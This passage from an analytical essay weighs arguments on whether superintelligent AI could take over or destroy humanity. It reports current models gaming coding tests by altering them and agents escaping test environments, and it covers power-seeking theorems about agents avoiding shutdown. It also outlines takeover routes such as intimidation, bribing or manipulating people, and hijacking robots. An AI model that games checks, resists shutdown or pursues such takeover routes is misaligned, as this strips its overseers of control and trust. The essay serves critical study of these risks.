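In both models, the competitors develop separately. In reality countries trade, and if they do, the trading bloc pulls ahead. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If every country gained access to the new technology at once, the others could trade among themselves and outgrow the United States, since their combined economy is three times as large. A country would therefore need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world on its own. Forethought thinks this is plausible for a country that leads in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar gain would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

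Forethought finds copying a more serious problem for the leader, which has to discover each new technology while its rivals can steal it, take it apart or imitate it. Sometimes they only need to hear about it. When OpenAI announced o1, an early reasoning model, it published a graph showing that performance improved as the model did more computing, which made similar systems much easier for others to build. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns against assuming that a head start in AI will last, because rapid gains in efficiency help the technology spread.

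The leader's own companies would also want to sell abroad. An American AI could earn a great deal by directing workers in German factories, but the robots those factories built would then be in Germany. Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. In a comment on LessWrong's copy of the essay, one reader argued that this will get easier once AIs replace human researchers, because no human spy can join a company staffed entirely by AIs in a data center. The reader thought that even a small country with a head start of years could then outgrow everyone else, if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

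A single company would have a harder time than a country. In a contribution to Grace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Otherwise the rest of the world, with vastly more people and money, would do more research and overtake it. A reader objected that the team wouldn't have to outproduce everyone, because it could defeat the world's armies or steal what others had made. Christiano answered that AI looks better suited to production than to war, so a company that grew very rich would be more likely to have its assets confiscated than to steal from the rest of the world. He agreed that a very fast jump in capability could give one group a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took everyone by surprise, but he thought such a jump unlikely.

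Many people therefore expect a crowd of AI projects to advance together, each only slightly behind the next, and coalitions to form against any that gets too far ahead. Kokotajlo (2019) argued against this view by analogy with historical cases in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, but later wrote that he had made a big mistake in his original argument. Grace also notes that AI could become far more capable than humanity without any single AI gaining a strategic advantage, because different owners might control different copies.

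This would protect the AIs from each other better than it would protect people. A hundred machines of similar strength could each be unable to dominate the others, yet any of them might be able to dominate humans. People would then depend on some machines being willing to defend them, and on the machines not finding it easier to cooperate with each other.

### Civilizations of very different ages

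Civilizations on different planets are unlikely to develop side by side like this. If two arise at random moments within a span of a billion years, the chance that they arise within 10,000 years of each other is about 1 in 50,000. The economist Wim Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that some may have a head start on humans of hundreds of millions of years. Even an economy that grew by only 0.01 percent a year would double about every 7,000 years, or 144 times in a million years. No physical system could sustain that much growth, so an older civilization would probably reach the limits of technology long before then, with or without a singularity.

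The same limits eventually help a younger civilization. If technology stops improving at some point, a civilization ten million years old may know as much as one a billion years old. The older one might still have more territory and industry, but it wouldn't have better weapons. A vast difference in age therefore creates a vast difference in capability mainly when one civilization is very young. Humans have had modern science for only a few centuries, so they would be weaker than almost any other civilization.

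Distance makes such an advantage harder to use, because an attacker has to send its weapons across many light-years while the defender has a whole planet's industry at home. Naudé describes a weapon that would not need to be physically transported, a computer program broadcast by radio that would take over the machines of anyone who received and ran it. It would travel at the speed of light but work only against a civilization with suitable computers and little caution.

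### From intelligence to power

On a single planet, a new superintelligence starts with whatever equipment its makers have connected it to, and people disagree about how much it could achieve from there. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *The free world must prevail*, writes that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. The Modern War Institute's *An algorithmic loosening of the atomic screw* considers a possible "wonder weapon" that could override an enemy's cyber defenses and disable its command systems. Such a weapon might be possible, but nobody can describe one in enough detail to check, and the claim that a much more intelligent machine would find a way is partly circular.

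Building factories takes much longer than copying software, which machines can do in minutes. Forethought imagines a company that has the world's only leading AI and expects to keep that lead for nine months. The company owns $1 trillion of productive equipment, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake the rest of the world in time, the company would have to double its equipment every month, reaching $512 trillion. Forethought had estimated that equipment might double about once a year soon after AI matches human abilities. At that rate, the company would end up with only about $1.7 trillion. Forethought later added that the scenario seems more plausible if the AI has already been through a software intelligence explosion, since a superintelligence might design equipment that reproduces much faster.

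New inventions also need testing, which takes time. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note the skeptics' point that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production. A superintelligence could replace some experiments with simulations, but only where existing measurements are good enough to make the simulations reliable. It might also be able to use equipment people had already built for other purposes. In a paper on robotics, RAND, an American research organization, warned that millions of robots could one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI, though it expected the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most contexts.

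Researchers also disagree about whether AI would help attackers more than defenders. Rendall and colleagues report fears that it could help attackers invent new biological weapons, find an enemy's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defense that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such efforts and even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. An attack on a nuclear force has to be almost perfect. If a country has ten submarines at sea and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, at least one still has a 40 percent chance of surviving to retaliate. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that if AI doesn't disrupt nuclear deterrence, the country that wins the race to build it will not "rule the world".

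This reasoning applies best to a contest between states, which have cities to lose. An AI that had turned on its makers might run on computers in many countries, including any that wanted to retaliate, and it might not be obvious who had attacked. The AI would still need electricity and chips, so it would have some reason to avoid a nuclear war, but it would be harder to threaten than a government.

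### RAND's study of extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND published in May 2025, is the most direct test of whether an AI could destroy humanity. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The researchers tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI could kill every human, not whether it would try, and they didn't count the collapse of civilization as extinction.

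The team considered nuclear war, disease and changes to the climate. It found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive because humans are so numerous and widespread. Disease looked more dangerous. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species, so an AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The team couldn't rule out extinction by this route, but it couldn't determine whether it was likely.

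The team thought ordinary global warming wouldn't cause extinction, because people could move toward the poles. But someone who secretly manufactured huge quantities of much stronger greenhouse gases might make the whole planet uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report as calling this "a true extinction threat" and a potential refutation of the hypothesis, although the team was unsure what AI would contribute.

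According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep running without people. The last is a serious obstacle for current AI, because power stations and data centers would soon fail if the people who maintain them died. He concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible, and that somebody might build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He opposed halting AI development, and recommended reducing nuclear stockpiles, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, watching for pandemics and funding research on AI safety.

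The study gives good reason to doubt that an AI could quickly kill everyone with weapons like those that exist now. It is less informative about a superintelligence, which might find a route the team didn't consider. The requirement that the AI want extinction also depends on the routes the team chose. A machine that covered the Earth with chip factories could starve people without aiming to kill them.

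The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns about such risks, raised a different objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940 killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' 9 million people, and the country surrendered. An AI could likewise take control by showing enough strength to make resistance seem hopeless, or by manipulating people and paying them to help. If it later wanted humans dead, it could kill them by any method and at any pace.

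This reply greatly weakens the obstacles that RAND identified. An AI that ruled over people could keep them alive to maintain its power stations until it had robots to replace them, and it could deal with isolated communities later. It would also need different abilities. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control. AI would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown, a list that doesn't include surviving without people.

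But the group's reply doesn't explain how an AI would acquire the strength to make people surrender, and one reader complained that it offers no concrete strategy. The Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country, and most of them could expect to live under its rule. People who believed that a machine would eventually kill them would have less reason to give up. The occupation also ended after five years, because defeating the Netherlands hadn't given Germany a decisive advantage over the countries still fighting it. An AI that controlled only part of the world would face the same danger.

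## Whether greater intelligence brings better values

Many people hope that an intelligence clever enough to dominate the world would also be wise enough not to harm others. If they are right, it would have either no reason to destroy its rivals or a moral objection to doing so, and the argument that it would destroy them fails.

People have given different reasons to hope that a superior intelligence would have better values. Some philosophers expect a superintelligence to reason its way to morality. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought aggressive civilizations would destroy themselves, so only peaceful ones would last long. Bostrom has suggested that advanced civilizations may share norms that newcomers have reason to respect.

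### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known reason to doubt that intelligence improves values is the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, which is something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence, he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligence might therefore care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, or about making as many paperclips as possible. He allowed a few exceptions. A very simple mind might not be able to hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

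The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. That view would support the orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom argued that the thesis doesn't depend on it. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate people, an agent might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or might become extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs.

The orthogonality thesis has a weak form and a strong form. In the weak form, an intelligent agent with a given strange goal could exist. Yudkowsky explains in *Orthogonality Thesis* that, in the strong form, creating such an agent involves no extra difficulty beyond working out how to achieve the goal. A superintelligence that wanted paperclips should then be no harder to build than one that wanted something kinder, if the two goals are equally easy to pursue. Yudkowsky imagines an alien who offers people a million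 dollars for every paperclip they make. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of paperclips.

The example supports the weak form well. If people can plan for paperclips as competently as for anything else, there could be a mind that does the same planning because it wants only paperclips. But the example is poor evidence for the strong form, because the people in it became intelligent through evolution and an ordinary upbringing, and they still have ordinary human desires. Whether an engineer could produce the same intelligence without those desires depends on how minds develop. Bostrom noted that a combination can be logically possible without being easy to build.

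The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond to the world's moral features and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other, pointing to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, engineers might find it hard to remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging its other abilities. The weak form would still be true, but the strong form would be harder to defend.

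The strong form therefore needs evidence about how real systems learn. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung finds some in reinforcement learning. Programmers can train a system to do well by almost any scoring rule they choose, if rewards aren't too rare. Some game-playing systems have learned to circle forever because doing so earned points, even though it made no sense as a way to play. But those systems have narrow abilities, and Dung leaves open whether just any rule could produce a system that handles a wide range of real-world tasks.

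Neither form predicts which goals AIs will actually have. A car that only turns left is possible, and may even be easy to build, but we can infer little from that about the cars on the road. Cooper (2022), in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, complains that people defend the modest claim that an AI need not be benign and then write as if intelligence and motives were almost unrelated in practice. The complaint is fair, because the weak form refutes the idea that a superintelligence must be good but doesn't show that a bad one is likely.

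### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, raise a different objection. The usual case for expecting disaster, as they summarize it, has two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect that people couldn't control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept both premises but argue that each uses "intelligence" in a different sense. The first refers to general intelligence, like that of humans but greater, which includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. The second refers to instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal.

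Müller and Cannon give the example of a program that plays Go. Existing programs play better than any human and threaten nobody, partly because they never consider anything beyond the board. A dangerous program would have to realize that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can think that far beyond the board would stop before it realized that some things matter more than Go. They think any line between the two kinds of thought looks arbitrary.

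Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the program could consider the question but would need a standard for answering it. Suppose a machine that wants paperclips wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It still wants paperclips while it is wondering, so it judges each choice by how many paperclips would result, and it will usually keep its goal. One exception is a case in which a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The machine would then rewrite its own goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

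One answer to the charge of arbitrariness is that being turned off matters to any agent that wants to win, whatever game it plays, whereas human suffering matters only to an agent that cares about humans or needs something from them. A Go program could agree that killing people causes suffering and kill them anyway. Instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving goals, is enough for both premises, because that skill would also make the machine hard to control.

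Häggström's reply assumes that the machine has one clear and stable final goal. People mostly don't, and they sometimes change their minds about what to live for. Dung suggests that humans' real final goals may be basic drives, such as hunger, which people don't revise either. He also suggests that training may fix an AI's goals separately from its reasoning, which might not be true of humans. It is unclear whether a superintelligence would resemble the paperclip machine or a person with a muddle of values. If it resembled the person, reflection might change its goals considerably, though not necessarily for the better.

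Müller and Cannon expect that a highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

### If morality is objective

A machine might still change its goals if there were a standard of right and wrong that didn't depend on what anyone wanted. For this to happen, Häggström says, objective moral truths would have to exist (a view called moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to learn them, and any such agent that knew them would have to act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and admits that if it holds, most of his reasoning about the paperclip machine fails.

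Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65 percent of metaethicists, the philosophers who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned toward moral realism. Only 41 percent favored moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has some motivation to do it. If the two opinions were independent, about 27 percent would hold both. Dung thinks the real share is probably lower, because realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

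He also argues that internalism wouldn't help. A professor might write excellent papers on ethics and feel no urge at all to behave well. Internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but they deny that the professor's statements are genuine moral judgments. They could say the same of a superintelligence that called killing wrong and then killed everyone, but that wouldn't prevent the killing. To rule out such a machine, someone would have to show that understanding morality changes what an agent wants.

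Even a perfectly moral superintelligence might be dangerous. Bostrom has noted that if pleasure were the only thing of value, the machine would have strong moral reasons to rearrange all available matter, including human brains, into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram. He suggested a compromise in which humans and other animals keep the Milky Way and the machine gets the other hundred billion galaxies.

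### Learning what one's goal is

The philosopher Steve Petersen argues for moral machines without assuming that moral truths exist. In *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016), he starts from how hard it is to specify a goal. A machine told to maximize paperclips would need to know whether staples count, and whether a paperclip still counts if it is only 20 nanometers long or nobody is left to use it. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so the machine has to learn what its final goal is. Because it has no deeper goal to check its answers against, Petersen proposes that it would look for coherence, adjusting its beliefs and goals until they fit together. It is far from clear how this would work, and *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) still lists learning final values as a problem.

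Petersen argues that coherence has to extend over time. A machine that can copy and redesign itself relies on its successors to continue its projects, even though they may not be the same individual. It should then see that it is itself a successor of its designers and interpret its goal in the light of theirs. For example, if its goal is to make paperclips, it would make useful ones, because its designers wanted them to hold paper. Because the designers also continue other people's purposes, the machine would end up trying to reconcile everybody's goals, which is close to ethical reasoning. Petersen gave about a 30 percent chance that superintelligences would automatically be highly ethical.

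The step from sharing goals with successors to sharing them with predecessors looks weak. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips has a good reason to give its successors the same goal, because that leads to more paperclips. Adopting its designers' wishes doesn't. People know that natural selection shaped them to leave descendants, yet many use contraception. Petersen's best answer is that while the machine is still unsure of its goal, its designers' intentions are good evidence about it. That may be true, but only if the machine already treats those intentions as evidence.

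Petersen concedes that his argument would not apply to a simple goal. Programmers might specify an object's alloy, shape and size so exactly that the machine had nothing left to learn about its goal. The argument also gives less reason to expect a machine to spare rivals other than its makers. A civilization that evolved around another star had no part in shaping the machine's purposes, so the machine would have less reason to consider that civilization's goals.

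### Sagan's selection argument

In Cato Unbound's *SETI, METI and the paradox of extraterrestrial life*, the scientist and novelist David Brin recounts Carl Sagan's argument that any civilization that lasted would be peaceful. Sagan thought that humanity had to grow up or annihilate itself with nuclear weapons, and that other species would face the same choice. Those that didn't cure themselves of aggression would wipe themselves out. The argument depends on which civilizations survive, so it doesn't require intelligence to improve anyone's values.

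Sagan and his colleague William Newman expected similar restraint in their 1983 reply to the physicist Frank Tipler. Tipler had argued that if older civilizations existed, their self-replicating probes would already have reached the Solar System. Sagan and Newman answered that such probes would multiply until they consumed much of the galaxy, so a sensible civilization would never build them and would destroy any it found. If the probes were intelligent, even a peaceful civilization would then be destroying another intelligence as a precaution.

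Even strong selection against aggression might leave some dangerous civilizations. Suppose 1,000 civilizations acquire weapons that could end them, and 900 are aggressive. If 99 percent of the aggressive ones destroy themselves, along with half of the peaceful ones, 9 aggressive and 50 peaceful civilizations survive. The aggressive share falls from 90 percent to about 15 percent, but a single aggressive civilization could destroy many others. The peaceful majority might stop it if they were close and advanced enough to act in time.

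The larger problem is that peace within a species doesn't imply peace toward others. In Sagan's scenario, a species dies because its members use terrible weapons on each other. Attacking a much weaker species 100 light-years away carries no such danger, so this selection doesn't remove species that would do it. Many kinds of ants cooperate closely within a colony but kill ants from other colonies. Harrison accepted that survivors would have overcome their self-destructive tendencies, but thought they might still destroy an expanding species out of prudence.

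Repression could also keep a species from destroying itself. Brin points out that most human societies with agriculture and metals became hierarchies in which a small class dominated everyone else. He suspects that similar rulers on other planets would forbid spaceflight because it might destabilize their rule. The ban would keep their species from attacking others, though not out of kindness, and the rulers might make an exception if they saw an outside threat.

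Sagan's argument gives some reason for hope. A species whose nations learned to stop treating each other as enemies might extend the same treatment to aliens. But machines can skip this process. A superintelligence that killed its makers would outlive them without having had to learn to live with equals.

### The cosmic host

A new superintelligence might behave well because it expected to meet something stronger. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that a "cosmic host" probably exists, meaning one or more beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. These beings could be old civilizations, superintelligences, gods, or the operators of a computer simulation in which humans live. If the universe is infinite, as it may be, it almost certainly contains very advanced civilizations somewhere.

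Members of the host might share norms because advanced minds tend to develop the same values, or because cooperation benefits them even when their values differ. Those too far apart to communicate could still predict each other's choices and adjust their own. Bostrom thinks humans would have prudential reasons to respect such norms, since the host might one day affect their interests, as well as moral ones. Similarly, a traveler sharing a sleeping compartment with people who want the window open has some moral reason to leave it open, even if he is strong enough to shut it. Bostrom concludes that people should try to build a superintelligence that would be a good cosmic citizen.

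Bostrom recognizes that this doesn't overcome the orthogonality thesis. He expects a superintelligence to understand the reasons for respecting the norms and to act on those that serve its own goals, but it may ignore the moral reasons unless it already has moral motives. The host would therefore restrain a machine that only wants to make paperclips mainly by threatening to leave it with fewer of them.

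The idea also assumes that advanced civilizations are rational, able to coordinate, and interested in what happens far away, that some of their preferences give others a reason to comply, and that newcomers can discover which ones. A message takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so negotiation and enforcement would be extremely slow. If a stronger party can impose a rule with almost no effort, the result is domination rather than a shared norm. The host's norms might not protect the weak at all. Bostrom lists giving more votes to more powerful civilizations as one way its members might share influence.

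A writer on LessWrong who raised several of these doubts in 2026 later tested whether language models find the idea persuasive. *ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI* describes 30 dilemmas, drawn from science fiction, fantasy and myth, in which a model had to choose among human welfare, reducing suffering and following the host's norms. (ECL is a theory of cooperation between distant agents that reason alike, and ASI is artificial superintelligence.) Without special instructions, Google's Gemini 3 Pro put the host's norms first 18 percent of the time, compared with 3 to 7 percent for two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus and 0 to 11 percent for two of OpenAI's GPT models.

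The writer then gave the models a "constitution", a statement of values, that expressed 90 percent confidence in the host. Gemini's figure rose to 35 percent, but Claude Opus 4.6 moved by only 3 points and GPT-5.1 moved slightly away from the host. Gemini shifted more, by 25 points, under a constitution that left out aliens and simulations and kept only abstract reasoning about which policies similar agents should adopt. This suggests that Gemini was probably not just reacting to mentions of aliens and simulations, although the second constitution also lacked the first's strict rule against severe suffering. In a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.1, the copy assigned to defend the host conceded to its critic.

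These are small tests, mostly with three runs per dilemma, and language models wrote the dilemmas. The models were also far from superintelligent. They showed no general attraction to cosmic norms, and their preferences differed by company, with Claude favoring human welfare and GPT favoring less suffering. Google's next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave answers closer to those of its competitors, but it moved toward human welfare and less suffering and away from the host. The writer suspects that safety training is a major reason most models resist the idea.

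## Destruction through a badly programmed superintelligence

A superintelligence with the wrong goal might destroy people without hating or fearing them. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) includes an early example in its list of ways the human race could die out. A machine told to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, and in the process kills the person who gave it the problem. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a similar outcome for a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers.

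Bostrom argued that the machine's makers had mistakenly made a subgoal its final goal. A subgoal is something an agent wants for the sake of something else. The person in the example presumably wanted the answer to design a bridge, for instance, or to satisfy their curiosity, and neither purpose can be served if everyone is dead. People seldom spell out such purposes, because other people take them for granted. The machine does the mathematics correctly, but it keeps working on the problem even after doing so has defeated the reason for wanting an answer.

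Bostrom assumed that the machine's intellectual advantage would make it powerful enough to do this. Even if he was right, the example works only if engineers could accidentally build a machine with such a goal, the goal would lead it to seize resources, and it would kill people rather than work around them.

### How training can produce the wrong goal

A superintelligence could be "badly programmed" without a programmer typing in a wrong instruction, because companies now train their AI systems instead of writing goals into the code. This also means that nobody can find out a system's goals by reading its code. In reinforcement learning, a system can learn the wrong goal because the scoring rule is wrong, or because a wrong goal happens to score as well as the right one.

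*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes two systems that earned their reward without doing what their designers intended. Engineers who wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick when it let go. It learned to stand the red brick on end and let it fall. Another agent was supposed to water tomatoes and was rewarded for minimizing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has imagined a superintelligence making the same kind of mistake. Its makers tell it to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives every living person several kinds of tumor, because that is the fastest way to test new drugs.

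Even a correct scoring rule can produce a system with the wrong goal. Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys, and it came to value collecting keys as well. In a place with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest wood where trees were plentiful, and it chopped as fast as it could. In new surroundings, it destroyed the forest. More training on the same cases wouldn't have helped, because the right goal and the wrong one lead to the same actions in those cases. Engineers would have to find a case in which the two goals lead to different actions. A system clever enough to recognize such a test might behave well until it was over.

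Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rely heavily on this problem in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They note that natural selection favored people who liked energy-rich food, yet their descendants buy sweeteners that contain almost no energy. They expect training to shape an AI's goals in similarly unpredictable ways, and therefore expect those goals to leave out human welfare, at least in any form people would recognize.

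Thorstad accepts that small errors are likely. A system that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would have the wrong goal, but nobody would die as a result. The argument requires a system that puts far too little weight on human survival, or so much weight on something else that survival hardly counts. He has seen no example of an error that large, and many of the known errors come from very simple systems. Modern language models understand a good deal about what people mean. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors. It answered no, because its goal would be to save lives and end suffering.

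The answer is good evidence that a capable machine wouldn't misunderstand the request as badly as Russell's machine does. It is much weaker evidence about what the machine would do, because a machine that knows why people object to a plan can give the right answer whether or not it shares the objection. How the machine behaves at work is better evidence of what it would do.

### Cheating by current models

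Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns its reward by cheating at the task. For example, programmers often check a language model's code by running tests on it. Instead of solving the problem, some models have altered the tests or written code that only produces the expected answers.

These systems are more complex than the one with the bucket. They presumably learned from the same sort of text that led GPT-4o to give its good answer, so a model can evidently understand what people want and still not do it. If agents also picked up cheating from one another, engineers who tested one agent at a time would misjudge how it behaves among others. But a model that cheats on some tasks and works honestly on others looks more like an employee who sometimes cuts corners than a machine with a single fixed goal.

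Companies have also disclosed that AI agents escaped their test environments. All this supports the claim that training can leave a system pursuing something its makers didn't intend, but it is little evidence about whether such a system would exterminate humanity. An agent that cheats on a test has no obvious further use for the world once it has passed. None of these agents had both the power to kill everyone and a goal that would have benefited from it. Whether a more powerful agent would kill everyone depends on what its goal would lead it to pursue next.

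### From a wrong goal to a struggle for resources

A machine programmed to make as many paperclips as possible will never have enough. One programmed to make ten might stop at ten, but even a limited goal can justify unlimited effort if the machine tries to make success as certain as it can. Bostrom's calculating machine might be 99.9 percent sure of its answer, and more computing power might raise that to 99.99 percent. If it has no other goal, it has no reason to refrain from turning the planets into computers. A machine that accepted any plan with a 99 percent chance of success would probably be safer, though it might still choose a destructive one.

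Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that advanced AI systems would develop similar drives almost regardless of their goals. They would protect their goals from modification and themselves from harm, and they would acquire resources and use them efficiently. A machine built to make paperclips would make fewer if people reprogrammed it to make staples, none if they switched it off, and more if it had more steel and electricity. The same reasoning applies to a machine built to calculate the digits of pi. Omohundro therefore warned that a system with a harmless goal isn't necessarily harmless. Bostrom later used the term instrumental convergence for the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means.

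A machine that acts on these drives will compete with people for matter and energy, and people could lose even if it never attacks them. Suppose machines start with the roughly 20 trillion watts that humanity uses now and double their energy use every year. That is about the pace at which Forethought expected productive equipment to multiply soon after AI matches human abilities. If the new energy came from nuclear power, after nine doublings the waste heat would equal about 8 percent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, enough to warm the planet by around 6°C. After 13 doublings, the waste heat would exceed the absorbed sunlight, and the surface would be far too hot for people.

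People would presumably try to stop this long before then. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) describes the result as an adversarial relationship between humans and machines that are working to gain and keep power. The machine already wanted people's land and electricity, and it now has a second reason to act against them, because it expects to end up with fewer paperclips if it lets them interfere.

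Some goals would give a machine no reason to conquer the world. For example, doing so would delay a machine that only wants to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible. Supporters of the argument tend to choose goals such as making paperclips or calculating pi, for which more resources are always useful, so they need some reason to think that these examples are typical.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

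Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, used mathematics to try to supply that reason. They represent the world as a finite set of states connected by actions. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal agent takes the path that brings it the most reward over time. The power of a state is how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions. Money gives power in this sense because it helps with many goals, and a person in chains has little power because chains hinder nearly all of them.

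In the paper's simplest example, an agent can enter a room on the right, enter a room on the left, or shut down forever. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent is stuck with one state's reward, which averages 1/2. In the right-hand room, the agent can choose the better of two states and stay there, and the larger of two random numbers averages 2/3. The left-hand room also has two states, but the agent can't remain in one of them, so the agent's power there lies between its power in the other two cases.

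The theorems apply to any reward function, random or not, and cover every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. Suppose an agent that cares only about the long run can end up in one of three states, shutdown, A or B, and the rewards for these are 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Shutdown gets the 3 in only two of the six possible orders. In the other four, the agent does best by avoiding shutdown. If there were 99 alternatives to shutdown instead of two, and all the rewards were different, shutdown would be best in only 1 percent of the arrangements. More generally, if one set of options contains a copy of another set, at least as many arrangements favor the larger set as favor the smaller one. The theorems imply that most reward functions would make it better to stay alive in the video game Pac-Man, even if they were unrelated to the game's real score.

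An agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown simply because being shut down leaves it with few options. People who expect a machine to want to survive are therefore not necessarily projecting a human instinct onto it.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover agents that act optimally in a finite world they can fully observe, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal and usually see only part of their surroundings. They only conjecture that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, and they write that the results don't prove that a superintelligence would seek power. They also show that seeking power can delay an agent in reaching its goal. Suppose one road leads to three towns and a shorter road leads to only two of them. The longer road keeps more options open, but it is the better choice only for a traveler whose favorite town is the third. If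 each town is equally likely to be the favorite, two travelers out of three should take the shorter road, even though it gives them less power.

### Objections to the theorems

Thorstad's most basic objection is that we can learn little about which goals an AI will have by counting the goals it could have. If he met an old lady who wanted to cross the street, he could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and most rearrangements of his values would favor a crime. Yet his upbringing and his ability to learn made it likely that he would end up with values that favor helping her. Likewise, if training shapes an AI's values at least moderately well, the number of terrible values it might have had hardly matters. Turner and colleagues acknowledge part of this, noting that designers usually try to choose a good reward function.

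Thorstad also proposes a trick to make the theorems favor something like shutdown. The trick replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of states in which the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep, and within which it can move freely but never leave. Dreamland offers more options than either room, so the theorems now imply that most reward functions favor going there. If that is right, engineers could make machines safe by offering them Dreamland. But a clever machine might see that counting 40 sheep is much the same as counting 41, in which case the number of states is not a good guide to its behavior.

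This is a strong objection to counting states. But it gives no reason to think that a paperclip machine would accept being shut down, because the machine would find no paperclips in Dreamland either. The case against that machine rests on its goal and doesn't need the theorems. The theorems were supposed to show that many other machines would behave the same way, and the objection matters a great deal to that claim.

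Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks what would follow if a superintelligence's desires were random. In a single choice between two acts, such desires are equally likely to favor either one, so a machine choosing between killing everyone and dancing the Macarena would be no more likely to kill everyone than to dance. He finds three broader tendencies. If there are more than two acts, the machine somewhat favors those whose results are more certain. In many situations it prefers to keep its present desires. It also favors acts that allow it more choices later, a finding that agrees with Turner and colleagues. For example, if it is offered a different prize each day for ten days and may take only one, the first prize will be its favorite only one time in ten, so it usually waits.

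Gallow doubts that these tendencies make extermination likely. An attack might be less predictable than peace because people would resist. A world without people might also offer fewer choices, because agents keep giving one another new decisions to make. Preferring to have more choices later is different from wanting to survive. Suppose a machine can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and if it survives the roulette, it faces the same choice again. A machine with random desires would often choose roulette, because so many possible plans begin with it. Even if these tendencies make an attack more likely, it could still be unlikely. A person picking a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will almost certainly pick neither.

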